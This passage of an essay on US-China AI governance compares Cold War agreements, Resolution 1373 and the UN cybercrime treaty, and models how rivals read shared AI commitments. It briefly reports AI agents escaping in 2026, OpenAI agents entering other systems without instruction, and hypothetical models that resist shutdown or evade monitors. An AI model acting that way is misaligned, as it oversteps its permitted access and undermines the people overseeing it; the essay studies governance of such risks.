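| Gallup, 2019, for the World Risk Poll | More than 150,000 people in 142 countries | Will AI mostly help or mostly harm people in the next 20 years? | Mostly harm: 9% in China, 47% in North America |
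| YouGov, 2023 | About 20,800 American adults | How concerned are you that AI will cause the end of the human race? | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Ipsos, 2024 | About 23,700 adults in 32 countries | Do products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks? | Yes: 83% in China, 39% in the United States, 36% in the Netherlands |
| Corvino, 2024 | About 1,000 students at Peking and Tsinghua universities | How likely are various causes of human extinction? | Misaligned AI came last, below nuclear war, pandemics and climate change |
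| Gallup, 2025 | More than 3,000 American adults | Should the government keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI then develops more slowly? | 80% yes |

Chinese respondents were much more optimistic than Americans in both international surveys. Ipsos warns that its online samples in China and several other countries are more urban, educated and affluent than the population. Sampling is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since Gallup found a similar one using a different method. About 80% of Corvino's students likewise expected AI to do more good than harm.

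None of these surveys asked directly whether people hold the survival norm. Someone can think that AI is the least likely cause of extinction and still believe it would be terribly wrong to risk causing extinction. YouGov's word "concerned" mixes how likely people think a disaster is with how much they worry about it. Gallup's 2025 question is more useful because it included a specific tradeoff, which most Americans said they would accept.

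That answer suggests that the American public and its government differ. President Trump's executive order makes testing voluntary for developers, whereas four in five respondents wanted to keep safety rules even if that meant slower development. They were not asked about any particular rule, however, and might disagree about how strict the rules should be.

In China, by contrast, the government may worry more about losing control of AI than the public does. Xi and the drafters of the country's AI safety framework have warned about loss of control, but the students put misaligned AI at the bottom of their list. About 85% of them wanted the government to regulate AI, and about 60% thought that nobody would develop it safely unless China and the United States cooperated. When Corvino asked about problems that AI might cause, surveillance worried them most. That concern fits badly with a security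 doctrine that puts the party's hold on power first. The students are not typical of the country, though some of them will probably build or regulate AI. All five surveys also predate the escapes of AI agents in 2026, which may have changed opinion in both countries.

### How far to trust answers from authoritarian states

People who fear their government may not tell a pollster what they think. Political scientists use a method called a list experiment to try to measure how much they conceal. Researchers randomly split respondents into two groups. One group sees three harmless statements, and the other sees the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the Communist Party". Each person reports only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals an opinion on any single one. If the first group agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 2.1, the difference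 of 0.6 implies that about 60% agree with the sensitive statement.

Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick (2024) used this method in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* More than 90% of their respondents supported the party when asked directly, but the list experiments put support between 50% and 70%. The researchers regard that as an upper limit, since some people may not trust the list to protect them. The gap varies among authoritarian states. Timothy Frye and colleagues ran list experiments in Russia in 2015 and concluded that most of President Putin's high approval was genuine, though the Russian government has punished dissent much more severely since it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

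Answering a question about whether AI products are useful is much less dangerous than answering one about the party, so the Chinese optimism is probably mostly sincere. We can be less sure that the students' support for government regulation was sincere, because it was also the safe answer. Their worry about surveillance is more credible because they had a reason to hide it.

Sincere survey answers can still reflect censorship, because people form their opinions of AI from what they are able to read, and a government that controls the news can influence those opinions. China also requires foreign organisations to work through licensed firms and get approval for their social surveys, which limits what they can ask. Surveys therefore reduce the ignorance that Walzer attributes to foreigners, but they help least with the questions most relevant to a government's claim to speak for its people.

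### Chinese and Western scientists

Scientists from China and the West have agreed on more definite rules than their governments have. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety, they issued joint statements in England in October 2023, Beijing in March 2024, Venice in September 2024 and Shanghai in July 2025. The signatories include two computer scientists who have won the Turing Award, Yoshua Bengio and Tsinghua University's Andrew Yao.

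In Beijing the scientists proposed "red lines" for AI systems. A system should not copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or act to increase its power unduly. It should not help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its designers or regulators. The Bletchley Declaration, issued four months earlier, contains no such prohibitions. In Venice the scientists warned that losing control of AI, or its malicious use, could be catastrophic for all humanity. They asked states to prepare for emergencies together and to fund research on ways to verify one another's safety claims. In Shanghai they called for red lines that outsiders could check.

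The signatories spoke for themselves, not for their countries. Before they met, they had read the same research and often trained in the same places. Yao, for example, earned his doctorates in the United States and taught there for decades before he moved to Tsinghua in 2004. Their agreement is therefore good evidence that experts in both countries see the same dangers, but weaker evidence that Chinese and American moral traditions independently produced the same rule.

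Yao's career resembles that of a figure Walzer describes, the native who studies at Paris or Oxford and comes home to judge local arrangements by imported principles. Walzer thinks such a person may be useful but prefers the connected critic. A Chinese scientist trained abroad can also be a connected critic, by explaining the dangers in terms that officials and citizens already use. Yao is well placed to do this because Xi wrote to him in 2024 to praise his work in China. But the red lines do not specify whose approval an AI system would need before it copied itself, so a Chinese official could adopt them all and still reserve that decision for the party.

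## Earlier norms that rival states shared and read differently

Rival states have agreed to the same wording before, and later disputes showed what each had meant by it. Two such texts date from the Cold War, one from the weeks after the September 2001 attacks, and one from long negotiations over online crime and security. None is about AI, so the comparisons with AI are inferences.

### Peaceful coexistence and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

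In May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two documents in Moscow. The Basic Principles described in general terms how their governments would treat each other, while the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles.

According to American Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy*, Soviet officials drafted the Basic Principles and the Americans accepted them without significant changes. The first principle, reproduced in The World and Japan Database's *Basic Principles of Relations* (1972), is that in the nuclear age "there is no alternative" to peaceful coexistence. The second commits both countries to avoid military confrontations and adds that efforts to gain "unilateral advantage at the expense of the other" are inconsistent with this aim. Within days, the two countries' UN ambassadors jointly asked the Security Council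 to circulate the text (Malik and Bush, 1972, *Letter dated 2 June 1972*).

Georgii Arbatov, who directed the Soviet institute for the study of the United States, explained in a party journal how Moscow understood the agreement. In *On Soviet-American Relations*, Arbatov (1973) was pleased that the Americans had accepted peaceful coexistence, which many of them had long dismissed as a communist trick. But he did not think this ended the contest between capitalism and socialism. Relations with the United States would "remain relations of struggle", and the aim was to keep the struggle from leading to war. He took the clause on unilateral advantage as a welcome break with the American belief in military superiority.

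The American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, applied the same clause to Soviet conduct in Angola, which became independent from Portugal in November 1975. Three movements were fighting for control of the country, and the Soviet Union and Cuba backed one of them. In a news conference printed in *The Department of State Bulletin* (1976), Kissinger said that Moscow had sent close to $200 million worth of military equipment in nine months, and that Cuba had sent between 5,000 and 7,000 troops. He thought this violated the principle of avoiding unilateral advantage, "which we have jointly enunciated".

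Brezhnev saw no violation of détente, the easing of tension between the two blocs. He told his party's congress in February 1976 that détente concerned relations between states and could not abolish the class struggle. *Brezhnev in buoyant mood*, a press report in Papers Past, records his claim that Angola was the victim of intervention by South Africa and "imperialist forces". He later said in Time's *An Interview with Brezhnev* that it would be unfair to expect peoples to give up the struggle for their rights in the name of détente. The United States was also involved in Angola. Kissinger's Senate testimony, in the State Department's *Department of State Bulletin*, confirms that President Ford had secretly armed the two rival movements, though Kissinger insisted that the United States sought no advantage.

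Kissinger warned that more such actions would threaten "the entire web" of relations with Moscow. The diplomat Raymond Garthoff, quoted by the National Security Archive, called 1976 a turning point because the Ford White House shelved détente until after that year's election. The quarrel over Angola was only one reason for the delay, as American conservatives were already attacking détente. But Kissinger refused to suspend the talks on limiting nuclear weapons because he did not regard them as a favour to the Soviet Union.

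The ABM Treaty gave the two governments less to argue about because it set numerical limits, which they could interpret without a theory of history. The text held by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library allows no more than a hundred launchers and a hundred interceptor missiles at a site protecting missile silos, all within a radius of 150 kilometres. An agreed statement in the Federation of American Scientists' copy sets a figure of three million for one kind of radar, calculated by multiplying its power in watts by the area of its antenna in square metres. Each government could count the other's launchers by satellite to check compliance.

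The definitions were easier to dispute. In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called "Star Wars", a programme to research weapons such as lasers in space. On 6 October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty allowed the United States to develop and test such weapons. The argument depended on three passages.

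| Passage | Restrictive reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Article II defines an ABM system as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars | These are the examples known in 1972, and later devices with the same purpose also count | Only these kinds of device count |
| Article V bans developing, testing or deploying space-based systems | The ban covers lasers in orbit | The ban does not cover lasers in orbit |
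| Agreed Statement D makes limits on systems using "other physical principles" a matter for later discussion | It concerns fixed, land-based systems | It concerns all new systems, so each side may test them but not deploy them without agreement |

The Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact* reports that the Soviet government responded that the American programme would violate the treaty. Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators in 1972, complained that the new reading would gut it, and many European allies also objected. Within weeks the secretary of state, George Shultz, promised to keep to the restrictive reading in practice, but maintained that the broad one was fully justified.

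The government gave up little by this promise. An internal paper published by the State Department's Office of the Historian had concluded that the traditional reading allowed all of a planned five-year, $26 billion research programme. The paper also advised keeping a firm basis for complaints about a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* explains that early-warning radars had to stand on a country's borders and face outwards, and this one was far inland. If the government had read its own obligations loosely, it would have found it harder to hold the Soviet Union to a strict reading.

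Congress also resisted the broad reading. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, defended it in a 1987 study, but the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty* notes that both governments had followed the restrictive reading for fifteen years. Senator Sam Nunn reviewed what officials had told the Senate before it approved the treaty and found that they had described the restrictive reading. The Los Angeles Times' *ABM Review Wrong on All Counts, Nunn Says* reports that Sofaer conceded his review of that record had been flawed. Congress then refused to fund tests that only the broad reading would allow.

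The Senate Foreign Relations Committee minority staff's *ABM Treaty Interpretation* accused the Soviet Union of a double standard for allowing itself the tests that it wanted to deny the United States. The Soviet foreign minister admitted in 1989 that the Krasnoyarsk radar was a violation, and the Clinton administration formally returned to the restrictive reading in 1993. The treaty ended in 2002 without any reinterpretation, after President George W. Bush used its withdrawal clause. Dawn's *The ABM Treaty* summarises that clause, which let either side leave on six months' notice if it judged its "supreme interests" to be in jeopardy.

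Antje Wiener, a political scientist who studies how people dispute the meaning of norms, would expect the Basic Principles to cause more trouble than the treaty. In *A Theory of Contestation* (2014), she argues that people readily accept broad norms in principle but attach different meanings to them in practice, and that detailed standards leave less to dispute. For *The Invisible Constitution of Politics* (2008), she interviewed British and German elites and found different understandings of norms that both countries had formally accepted. Consistent with her argument, nobody in 1985 reinterpreted the treaty's limit on launchers, but a new technology reopened the question of what the treaty covered.

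Most of what Washington and Beijing have jointly said about AI resembles the Basic Principles. If they promised not to seek unilateral advantage through AI, each could describe its own next model as ordinary progress and its rival's as a bid for dominance. They have no equivalent of the ABM Treaty for AI. They could try to set a numerical limit on the computing power that developers use for training, but better algorithms let developers get the same abilities from less computing. The definition of an ABM system lasted thirteen years before anyone in power challenged it, but a definition of a dangerous AI model would probably be challenged much sooner.

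### The Helsinki Final Act

In August 1975 the leaders of 35 states, including the Soviet Union, the United States and nearly every country in Europe, met in Helsinki and signed a political declaration, the *Final Act* of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE, 1975). The *Final Act* lists ten principles. Under one, all frontiers in Europe are inviolable. Others forbid intervention in a state's internal affairs and require respect for human rights, including freedom of thought and religion. The signatories also confirmed the right of individuals "to know and act upon" their rights and duties in this field, and agreed to apply all ten principles equally.

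The Soviet government wanted the conference mainly to secure the borders it had imposed on eastern Europe after 1945. Badalassi and Snyder report in *The CSCE and the End of the Cold War* that the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, regarded frontiers and non-interference as matters of war and peace, unlike access to foreign newspapers or permission to join a foreign spouse. Brezhnev told the French president that he favoured more contact between peoples, but that if anyone used such issues to shake the Soviet system, "our answer will be a strong 'no'". Afterwards, a Soviet speaker praising the agreed principles at the UN named sovereignty, frontiers, territorial integrity and non-intervention. He did not name human rights, which he left among the "other basic principles".

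Western European governments had agreed to the conference on condition that it also covered human rights and contact between ordinary people. Their diplomats got human rights onto the same list as sovereignty, which weakened the Soviet argument that how a state treats its citizens is nobody else's business. They also secured a provision that lets states change their borders peacefully and by agreement, so the Soviet reading of frontiers was not the only possible one. West Germany wanted this provision so that the two German states could one day unite.

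The *Final Act* required every signatory to publish it, and Soviet newspapers did. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov announced a group in Moscow to monitor how the government carried out the Act. Snyder (2016) describes it as the first non-governmental group of its kind. Similar groups followed in Ukraine and Lithuania. In Czechoslovakia, dissidents including the playwright Václav Havel formed Charter 77.

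Before Orlov's group existed, the KGB head, Yuri Andropov, had told the Soviet leadership in a document that the state would have to go on jailing dissidents despite the attention abroad. He reported that the country held 860 political prisoners. Between 1971 and 1974 his officers had also given 63,108 people "prophylactic treatment", meaning warnings intended to stop dissent early. The National Security Archive's *Moscow Helsinki Group 40th Anniversary* (2016) summarises the document.

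Orlov asked an American diplomat in Moscow to get his group official recognition and to have governments use its reports at the next review conference. Andropov reported the request to the leadership and promised measures to compromise the group's members and end their activity. Police arrested Orlov in 1977, and a court later sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp followed by internal exile. By 1982 so few members remained free that the Moscow group disbanded.

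Even so, the KGB had to defend the government's good faith by a standard the government had signed. In a January 1977 memo, translated by the National Security Archive, it did not argue that the human rights clauses were worthless, but complained that the monitors were trying to "place in doubt the sincerity" of Soviet efforts to carry out the agreement. The monitors used the agreement much as Walzer's scribes used the pharaohs' promises. Orlov and Havel fit his description of connected critics, though their language came from an international negotiation as well as from their own societies.

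The signatories also agreed in the text to hold follow-up conferences, and the meetings in Belgrade, Madrid and Vienna gave foreigners a regular occasion to repeat the dissidents' complaints. Snyder (2011), in *Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War*, argues that a network of activists across borders made human rights central to diplomacy between East and West. From 1986 non-governmental organisations could attend the official discussions in Vienna. Westerners also used the principles at home. Badalassi and Snyder's volume includes a study of how the NAACP, the largest American civil rights organisation, cited them against the United States.

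It is harder to say how much the Final Act contributed to the end of communist rule. Badalassi and Snyder write that many historians credit it with some influence while others disagree, and that Gorbachev's reforms and eastern Europe's failing economies are rival explanations. Havel had been a leading critic for more than a decade before the marches of 1989 that Walzer watched on television. Those years still support Wiener's point that disputes can strengthen a norm when the people it affects can take part in them.

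The Helsinki model changed again in Asia. In *How Ideas Spread* (2004), the international relations scholar Amitav Acharya studied how South-east Asian governments responded after Australian and Canadian ministers proposed a similar conference for Asia in 1990. The governments at first resisted. They later accepted discussing security with rivals, but adapted the practice to their own habits of informal consultation, consensus and non-interference, and founded the ASEAN Regional Forum in 1994. They did not adopt Helsinki's human rights provisions. Acharya calls this process localization, in which local leaders rebuild a foreign idea until it fits their existing beliefs. It differs from Walzer's reiteration because the norm comes from outside, though Walzer also allows for borrowing.

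Citizens could hold their leaders to promises about AI, as they did with those made at Helsinki. But Xi's and Trump's statements on AI include nothing like the individual's right to know and act, and no conference is responsible for checking whether governments have kept their word. Evidence would also be harder to get. Orlov's colleagues could learn who was in prison by talking to families, but an AI company's neighbours cannot tell whether one of its models has evaded its monitors. The company's own employees are best placed to know. Fourteen years passed between the signing at Helsinki and the fall of the Berlin Wall, which may be too slow for a norm meant to prevent a catastrophe.

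### Resolution 1373 and the meaning of terrorism

Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1373, which bound every member state. States had to freeze terrorists' assets, deny them refuge, make terrorist acts serious crimes in domestic law and report on their progress within ninety days. The resolution did not define terrorism, but it barred states from accepting a claim of political motivation as grounds for refusing to extradite an alleged terrorist.

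The Council could have borrowed a definition of terrorism from a 1999 treaty against its financing, which covered, among other things, acts intended to kill or seriously injure civilians in order to intimidate a population or coerce a government. But states had argued for decades about whether armed resistance to foreign occupation could be terrorism, and a debate over definitions would have delayed the resolution. Jeremy Greenstock, the British ambassador who chaired the committee that monitored its implementation, told the General Assembly that "what looks, smells and kills like terrorism is terrorism".

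Greenstock's remark describes thin morality rather well, although he was not discussing Walzer. People everywhere could recognise the murder of office workers in New York as wrong without sharing a theory of political violence. But the resolution called for prosecutors, police and banks to act against terrorists, and somebody first had to decide who counted as one.

Governments classified groups as terrorist according to what they already feared. Syria told the UN Security Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee that it distinguished terrorism from legitimate resistance to occupation, and it counted Palestinian armed groups as resistance. Three months before the September 11 attacks, China, Russia and four Central Asian states had signed a convention that grouped terrorism with separatism and extremism. In January 2002 the Chinese government published an account of "East Turkistan" terrorists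 in Xinjiang that described separatists there as part of an international terrorist threat. Localization also explains these readings, but here the local beliefs included each government's view of who its enemies were.

In response, nearly all states have joined the treaty on terrorist financing, which only four had ratified before the September 2001 attacks. Human Rights Watch, in *In the Name of Security* (2012), counted more than 140 countries that had passed or revised counterterrorism laws since the attacks, and found that many of these laws defined terrorism vaguely and gave the police wide powers. Kent Roach, a Canadian legal scholar who compared several countries in *The 9/11 Effect* (2011), blamed the Security Council for demanding tough laws without first agreeing on what they should cover.

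Some governments used the laws against critics. In 2012 an Ethiopian court used the country's 2009 law to sentence the journalist Eskinder Nega to eighteen years in prison after he wrote about the Arab uprisings. Saudi Arabia's 2014 law defined terrorism to include acts that harmed the state's reputation, and a terrorism court convicted the women's rights campaigner Loujain al-Hathloul in 2020. The UN's special rapporteur on human rights and counterterrorism, Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, reported in 2019 that about two thirds of the relevant complaints her office had raised with governments since 2005 concerned measures against civil society. Her office writes to governments when it hears of abuses, so the figure does not measure the share of all counterterrorism cases that are abusive.

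Democracies stretched the new powers as well. In 2008 Britain used its Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act of 2001 to freeze the assets of Landsbanki, a failing Icelandic bank. Nobody suspected the bank of terrorism, but Parliament had written the power to cover threats to the economy too. In December 2001 Sweden handed two Egyptian asylum seekers to American agents, who flew them to Cairo. The UN Committee against Torture later found that Sweden had broken its obligations in one of their cases.

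Domestic opposition made some difference. Beth Whitaker's *Exporting the Patriot Act?* (2007) found that governments in some developing countries had used anti-terrorism laws against political opponents, while in others public resistance had held the laws back. In Kenya, lawyers, Muslim organisations and members of parliament opposed such a bill in 2003, and the government withdrew it. Kenya did not pass an anti-terrorism law until 2012.

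The resolution's effect is hard to separate from what these governments would have done anyway. Ethiopia and Saudi Arabia had jailed critics long before 2001. The resolution gave such governments a respectable reason for new powers and gave foreign officials a reason to welcome laws they might otherwise have condemned. Three years later, in Resolution 1566, the Council described the acts it had in mind, but by then many states had written their own definitions.

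This is the most worrying precedent for AI. If an AI system caused a disaster, the Security Council might again act within weeks and require every state to suppress "dangerous AI" or its "misuse" before defining either term. China's ambassador has listed extremists among those who must not misuse AI, and Chinese officials have applied the word "extremism" to peaceful religious practice in Xinjiang.

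A norm against AI catastrophe could fail in the opposite direction from the norm against terrorism. Governments tend to apply terrorism laws too widely because terrorists are usually the state's enemies. But the most dangerous AI systems may come from a government's own armed forces or from companies it regards as national assets, and it would be tempted to apply the rule to them too narrowly. A vague rule could lead the same country to make both errors.

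### Cybersecurity and information security

In 1998 Russia proposed the first UN resolution on "information security", and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote. American and European officials more often use the term "cybersecurity". Both terms cover the protection of computers and networks from attack, so diplomats could work together on the subject for years before they had to agree on its scope.

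For Western governments, cybersecurity chiefly means keeping intruders out of systems and data. Russia and China also count some information as a threat because of its effect on readers, so a newspaper article could be a security problem even if nobody hacked anything. In 2009 they and four Central Asian neighbours, as members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, adopted an agreement whose list of threats includes information that harms another state's political system or its "spiritual, moral and cultural environment". In 2011 China and Russia, with two of those neighbours, proposed a code of conduct at the UN that would have committed states to curb information that undermined other countries' stability.

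UN diplomats found wording that both Western and Russian delegates could accept. A working group that ran from 2021 to 2025 dealt with "security of and in the use of" information and communications technologies. A Western delegate could read "security of" as protecting the systems, and a Russian delegate could read "in the use of" as covering what people did with them.

Criminal law needed more exact terms. The United States and most European countries preferred a 2001 treaty, the Budapest Convention. Russia refused to join it, partly because one clause allows investigators some access to data stored abroad without asking the government there. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted by 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to start drafting a new treaty, as Russia wanted. Russia's 2021 draft included crimes of extremism and of inciting subversive activity. Western delegations wanted a short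 list of offences such as breaking into computers.

The resulting treaty's title includes both ideas. Verdragenbank's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, gives the full title, which also mentions crimes committed "by means of" information technology and the sharing of electronic evidence of serious crimes. Western governments largely got the list of offences they wanted, which includes illegal access, online fraud and the sexual abuse of children, but not extremism or subversion.

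The provisions on evidence are much wider. States must help one another collect electronic evidence of any serious crime, which the convention defines as one that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. Each state decides which acts carry such a sentence. If a country punishes insults to its president with up to five years in prison, an insult posted online is a serious crime there, and its police can ask another state for the author's data.

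The convention lets the other state refuse a request if the act is not a crime under its own law, or if it has good grounds to believe that the request aims to punish someone for political opinions. Resolution 1373, by contrast, ruled out political motivation as an objection to extradition. Under another clause, nothing in the convention permits the suppression of free expression or other rights. Iran tried to delete that clause in the final session and lost by 102 votes to 23. But the right to refuse does not protect a dissident whose data is held in a country willing to help, and two governments with similar laws against dissent could use the convention to pursue each other's critics.

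The General Assembly adopted the convention on 24 December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025, according to UNODC, the UN's office on drugs and crime. Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime* reports that 72 states signed at the ceremony, including Australia, Austria and Belgium as well as Belarus, China and Russia. The United States sent its ambassador but did not sign, and a State Department spokesperson told The Record that it was still reviewing the treaty.

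Signing does not bind a state to the whole treaty, and the convention takes effect ninety days after the fortieth ratification, according to the United Nations. Azerbaijan ratified it in April 2026. Viet Nam did so the same month, becoming the third state to ratify it, according to Việt Nam News' *Viet Nam deposits instrument of ratification for UN Convention against Cybercrime*. Nobody can yet know how police forces will use it. Human rights groups' fears and prosecutors' hopes are both based on the text and on how the same governments have behaved under older laws.

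This case is the closest to AI because many of the same governments are bringing the same disagreement to it. *Anquan* covers both a computer fault and a threat to the party's rule, and a chatbot can produce both malicious code and forbidden opinions. Negotiators on AI could therefore agree on a short list of dangerous acts, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and still reopen the old dispute when deciding which users' records to share.

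The convention also shows the limits of a treaty on crime. Its ban on illegal access applies to people who break in intentionally, but does not clearly apply to an AI agent that breaks into another company's systems without anyone's instruction, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. It also does not require a government to restrain its own laboratories, as the survival norm would have to.

### What the four cases suggest together

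States that signed the same words did not come to read them more alike. Brezhnev's view of coexistence in 1976 was the same as Arbatov's in 1973, and Russia and China have pressed their idea of information security for more than two decades. The different readings mattered less until they led to disputes about what someone could do next, as happened over Angola, a plan for lasers in space, and a group of dissidents with a copy of the Final Act. Governments may likewise find it easy to agree on human control of AI until one of them has a system that another wants stopped.

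The human rights clauses agreed at Helsinki were vague, and reading them broadly helped citizens because the clauses limited how governments could treat them. Resolution 1373 was also vague, but it required governments to act against certain people, so a broad reading helped the governments instead. A norm against AI catastrophe would both restrain states and companies that build dangerous systems and give officials reasons to monitor the people who use them. Whether a vague version protected or endangered people would depend partly on which provisions governments chose to read broadly.

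Precise wording narrowed the disputes without ending them. American officials in 1985 had to argue about a definition in the ABM Treaty, and a senator could check their argument against the record. Kissinger had no comparable way to show that Brezhnev had misread "unilateral advantage". But the ABM Treaty also had a withdrawal clause, which the United States eventually used.

These four cases are illustrations, chosen because the parties' readings differed and the differences were recorded. Agreements that everyone understood the same way attract less attention, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often shared norms fail. They also differ in legal force, and in each case the outcome depended on the balance of power, domestic politics and changes of leader as well as on the wording.

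## Which commitments hold when the readings differ

Two governments can accept the same sentence about AI but disagree about which acts it forbids. Let D be the set of acts that a democratic government thinks the sentence forbids, and let A be the set that an authoritarian government thinks it forbids. Both governments accept a ban on the acts that are in both sets (D ∩ A). They disagree about acts that are in only one set, and acts in neither set are permitted under both readings. Failing to do something, such as failing to report an accident, also counts as an act, so the model covers duties as well as prohibitions.

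### An invented example

Suppose two fictional governments agree that AI must stay under human control so that it does not cause a catastrophe. Each then marks which acts on a list of ten it thinks the agreement forbids.

| Act | Democratic government | Authoritarian government |
|---|---|---|
| Letting an AI system launch a nuclear weapon | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Helping a private group design a biological weapon | Forbidden | Forbidden |
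| Releasing a model that resists shutdown | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Running a system after it stops obeying its developers | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Using AI to find and jail peaceful critics | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Concealing a serious AI accident | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Training a very large model without outside tests | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Releasing a chatbot that criticises the other country's rulers | Allowed | Forbidden |
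| Cutting off the other country's supply of advanced chips | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Using AI to sort satellite photographs | Allowed | Allowed |

The democratic government forbids seven of the ten acts, and the authoritarian government forbids six. Both forbid four of the same acts, so they disagree about five, three that only the democratic government forbids and two that only the authoritarian government forbids. Both allow the remaining act.

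A dispute starts only when one government does something the other thinks it promised not to do. The democratic government would protest if the authoritarian one used AI to help jail its critics, and the authoritarian government would protest if the democratic one cut off its supply of chips. Each would think the other had broken its promise, and each could cite the same sentence as evidence.

A change in definition can turn a shared ban into a disputed one. Suppose the authoritarian government counts a system as under human control as long as officials can cut the power to the building. It would then allow developers to keep running a disobedient system in a data centre with a working switch. Only the democratic government would still forbid this, so the number of shared bans would fall from four to three and the number of disputed acts would rise to six.

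Governments can also create agreement by the way they define a term. The democratic government objects to concealing an accident from the public, while the authoritarian government treats accidents as state secrets. If they define "concealing" as keeping an accident from the other government, both may be able to accept the ban. The shared bans would rise from four to five and the disputed acts would fall to four. But the democratic government could no longer call secrecy towards the public a breach of the agreement.

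The numbers don't measure importance. The ban on letting a machine launch a nuclear weapon may matter more than all five disputed acts together. The model also assumes that each government reports its own reading honestly and keeps to it, and that is much easier to check for some commitments than for others.

### Five commitments

The United States and China have accepted the first two commitments in this table in some form. The other three are proposals or possibilities.

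| Commitment | Terms to settle first | Who would decide whether someone broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Notifying the other government of AI incidents | "Incident", "serious", "national security" | At first, the government that knows of the incident |
| Human authorisation of nuclear use | "Control", "decision" | Nobody outside the chain of command, at least before a launch |
| Limits or reporting on large training runs | "Large", "training run" | Whoever can see the developer's records |
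| A duty to halt dangerous development | "Dangerous", "development", "halt" | The developer or its own government |
| Inspection | "Site", "access", "secret" | Inspectors, wherever governments admit them |

#### Incident notification

In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, written on behalf of the American research institute IAPS, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh propose a rule for when to use such a channel. They define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. A gradual decline in a model's performance would not qualify.

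Their definition would probably leave out a case from June 2026, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. But ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) describes the American proposal as covering incidents that "could threaten national security", and a government might well count an intrusion into a state health service as one.

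Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that China's security concerns about AI include the security of the Communist Party. If an American model spread rumours about the Chinese leadership, Beijing might therefore consider it an incident while Washington did not.

American and Chinese security experts warn that one country's AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyber operation. The other government might then have only minutes to decide whether it was under attack, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Elmgren and Koh would restrict the channel to technical facts and exclude arguments about blame. An official could then warn that a system was attacking foreign networks before anyone had established who was responsible.

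They also want notification to be voluntary, so a government that kept quiet would break no rule. Lonergan classes the planned dialogue and channel as confidence-building measures, which aim to reduce secrecy and misunderstanding between rivals, rather than as arms control. Neither has any means of enforcement or verification. The commitment can hold under very different readings partly because it requires so little.

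Better definitions would not prevent every failure. The Beijing–Washington hotline already existed when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and when an American and a Chinese military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. Both incidents were obviously serious, but Elmgren and Koh report that calls on the hotline went unanswered each time. A separate defence line requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, which would be too slow if an AI system were spreading between networks. Elmgren and Koh suggest regular exchanges in quiet periods and civilian hosts, because military channels are more likely to close during a political dispute.

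One possible Chinese host is the CAC, the internet regulator, working with the foreign ministry. The CAC is both a state body and an organ of the Communist Party, and Elmgren and Koh recommend using its state identity. But the same officials would have to decide whether a threat to the party was an AI incident.

#### Nuclear use

The 2024 commitment to human control over nuclear use does not define what counts as a human decision. Suppose a leader signs a standing order to launch missiles if sensors detect a nuclear explosion in the capital. One government could say that the leader made the decision in advance, while another could say that the order leaves the decision to the sensors.

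A leader who makes the final decision can still make it badly because of AI. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that existing systems could amplify people's cognitive blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis.

Banning AI from every part of the nuclear system would avoid that problem but also forbid some useful applications. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) argues that AI could strengthen human control in some contexts. It treats an application as lower-risk when, among other conditions, people have time to review the output and can isolate the system if it fails. A program that schedules maintenance might meet those conditions more easily than one that identifies incoming missiles. The governments would need to agree on where to draw the line, and neither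 is likely to let the other examine its warning software.

Still, the core of the commitment, that no machine may launch a nuclear weapon on its own, has a good chance of holding. Each government has its own reason to want it. An American president answers to voters for a decision to go to war, while a ruler who has spent years gathering power is unlikely to hand the most important decision to software. Lonergan also cites an official paper from 2021 in which China warned, well before it made the commitment, that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts.

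#### Training runs

A rule about large training runs can use a number instead of a word like "dangerous". President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore have been above the European threshold but below the American one.

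Both governments could adopt the same threshold and still disagree about what counts towards it. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model, then 3 × 10²⁵ on a further stage in which the model practises tasks and learns from rewards. If these are two runs, both fall below a threshold of 10²⁶. If they are one run, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶ and the developer has to report it. The drafters would also have to decide whether to count the computing that produced the training data, and whether military projects are exempt.

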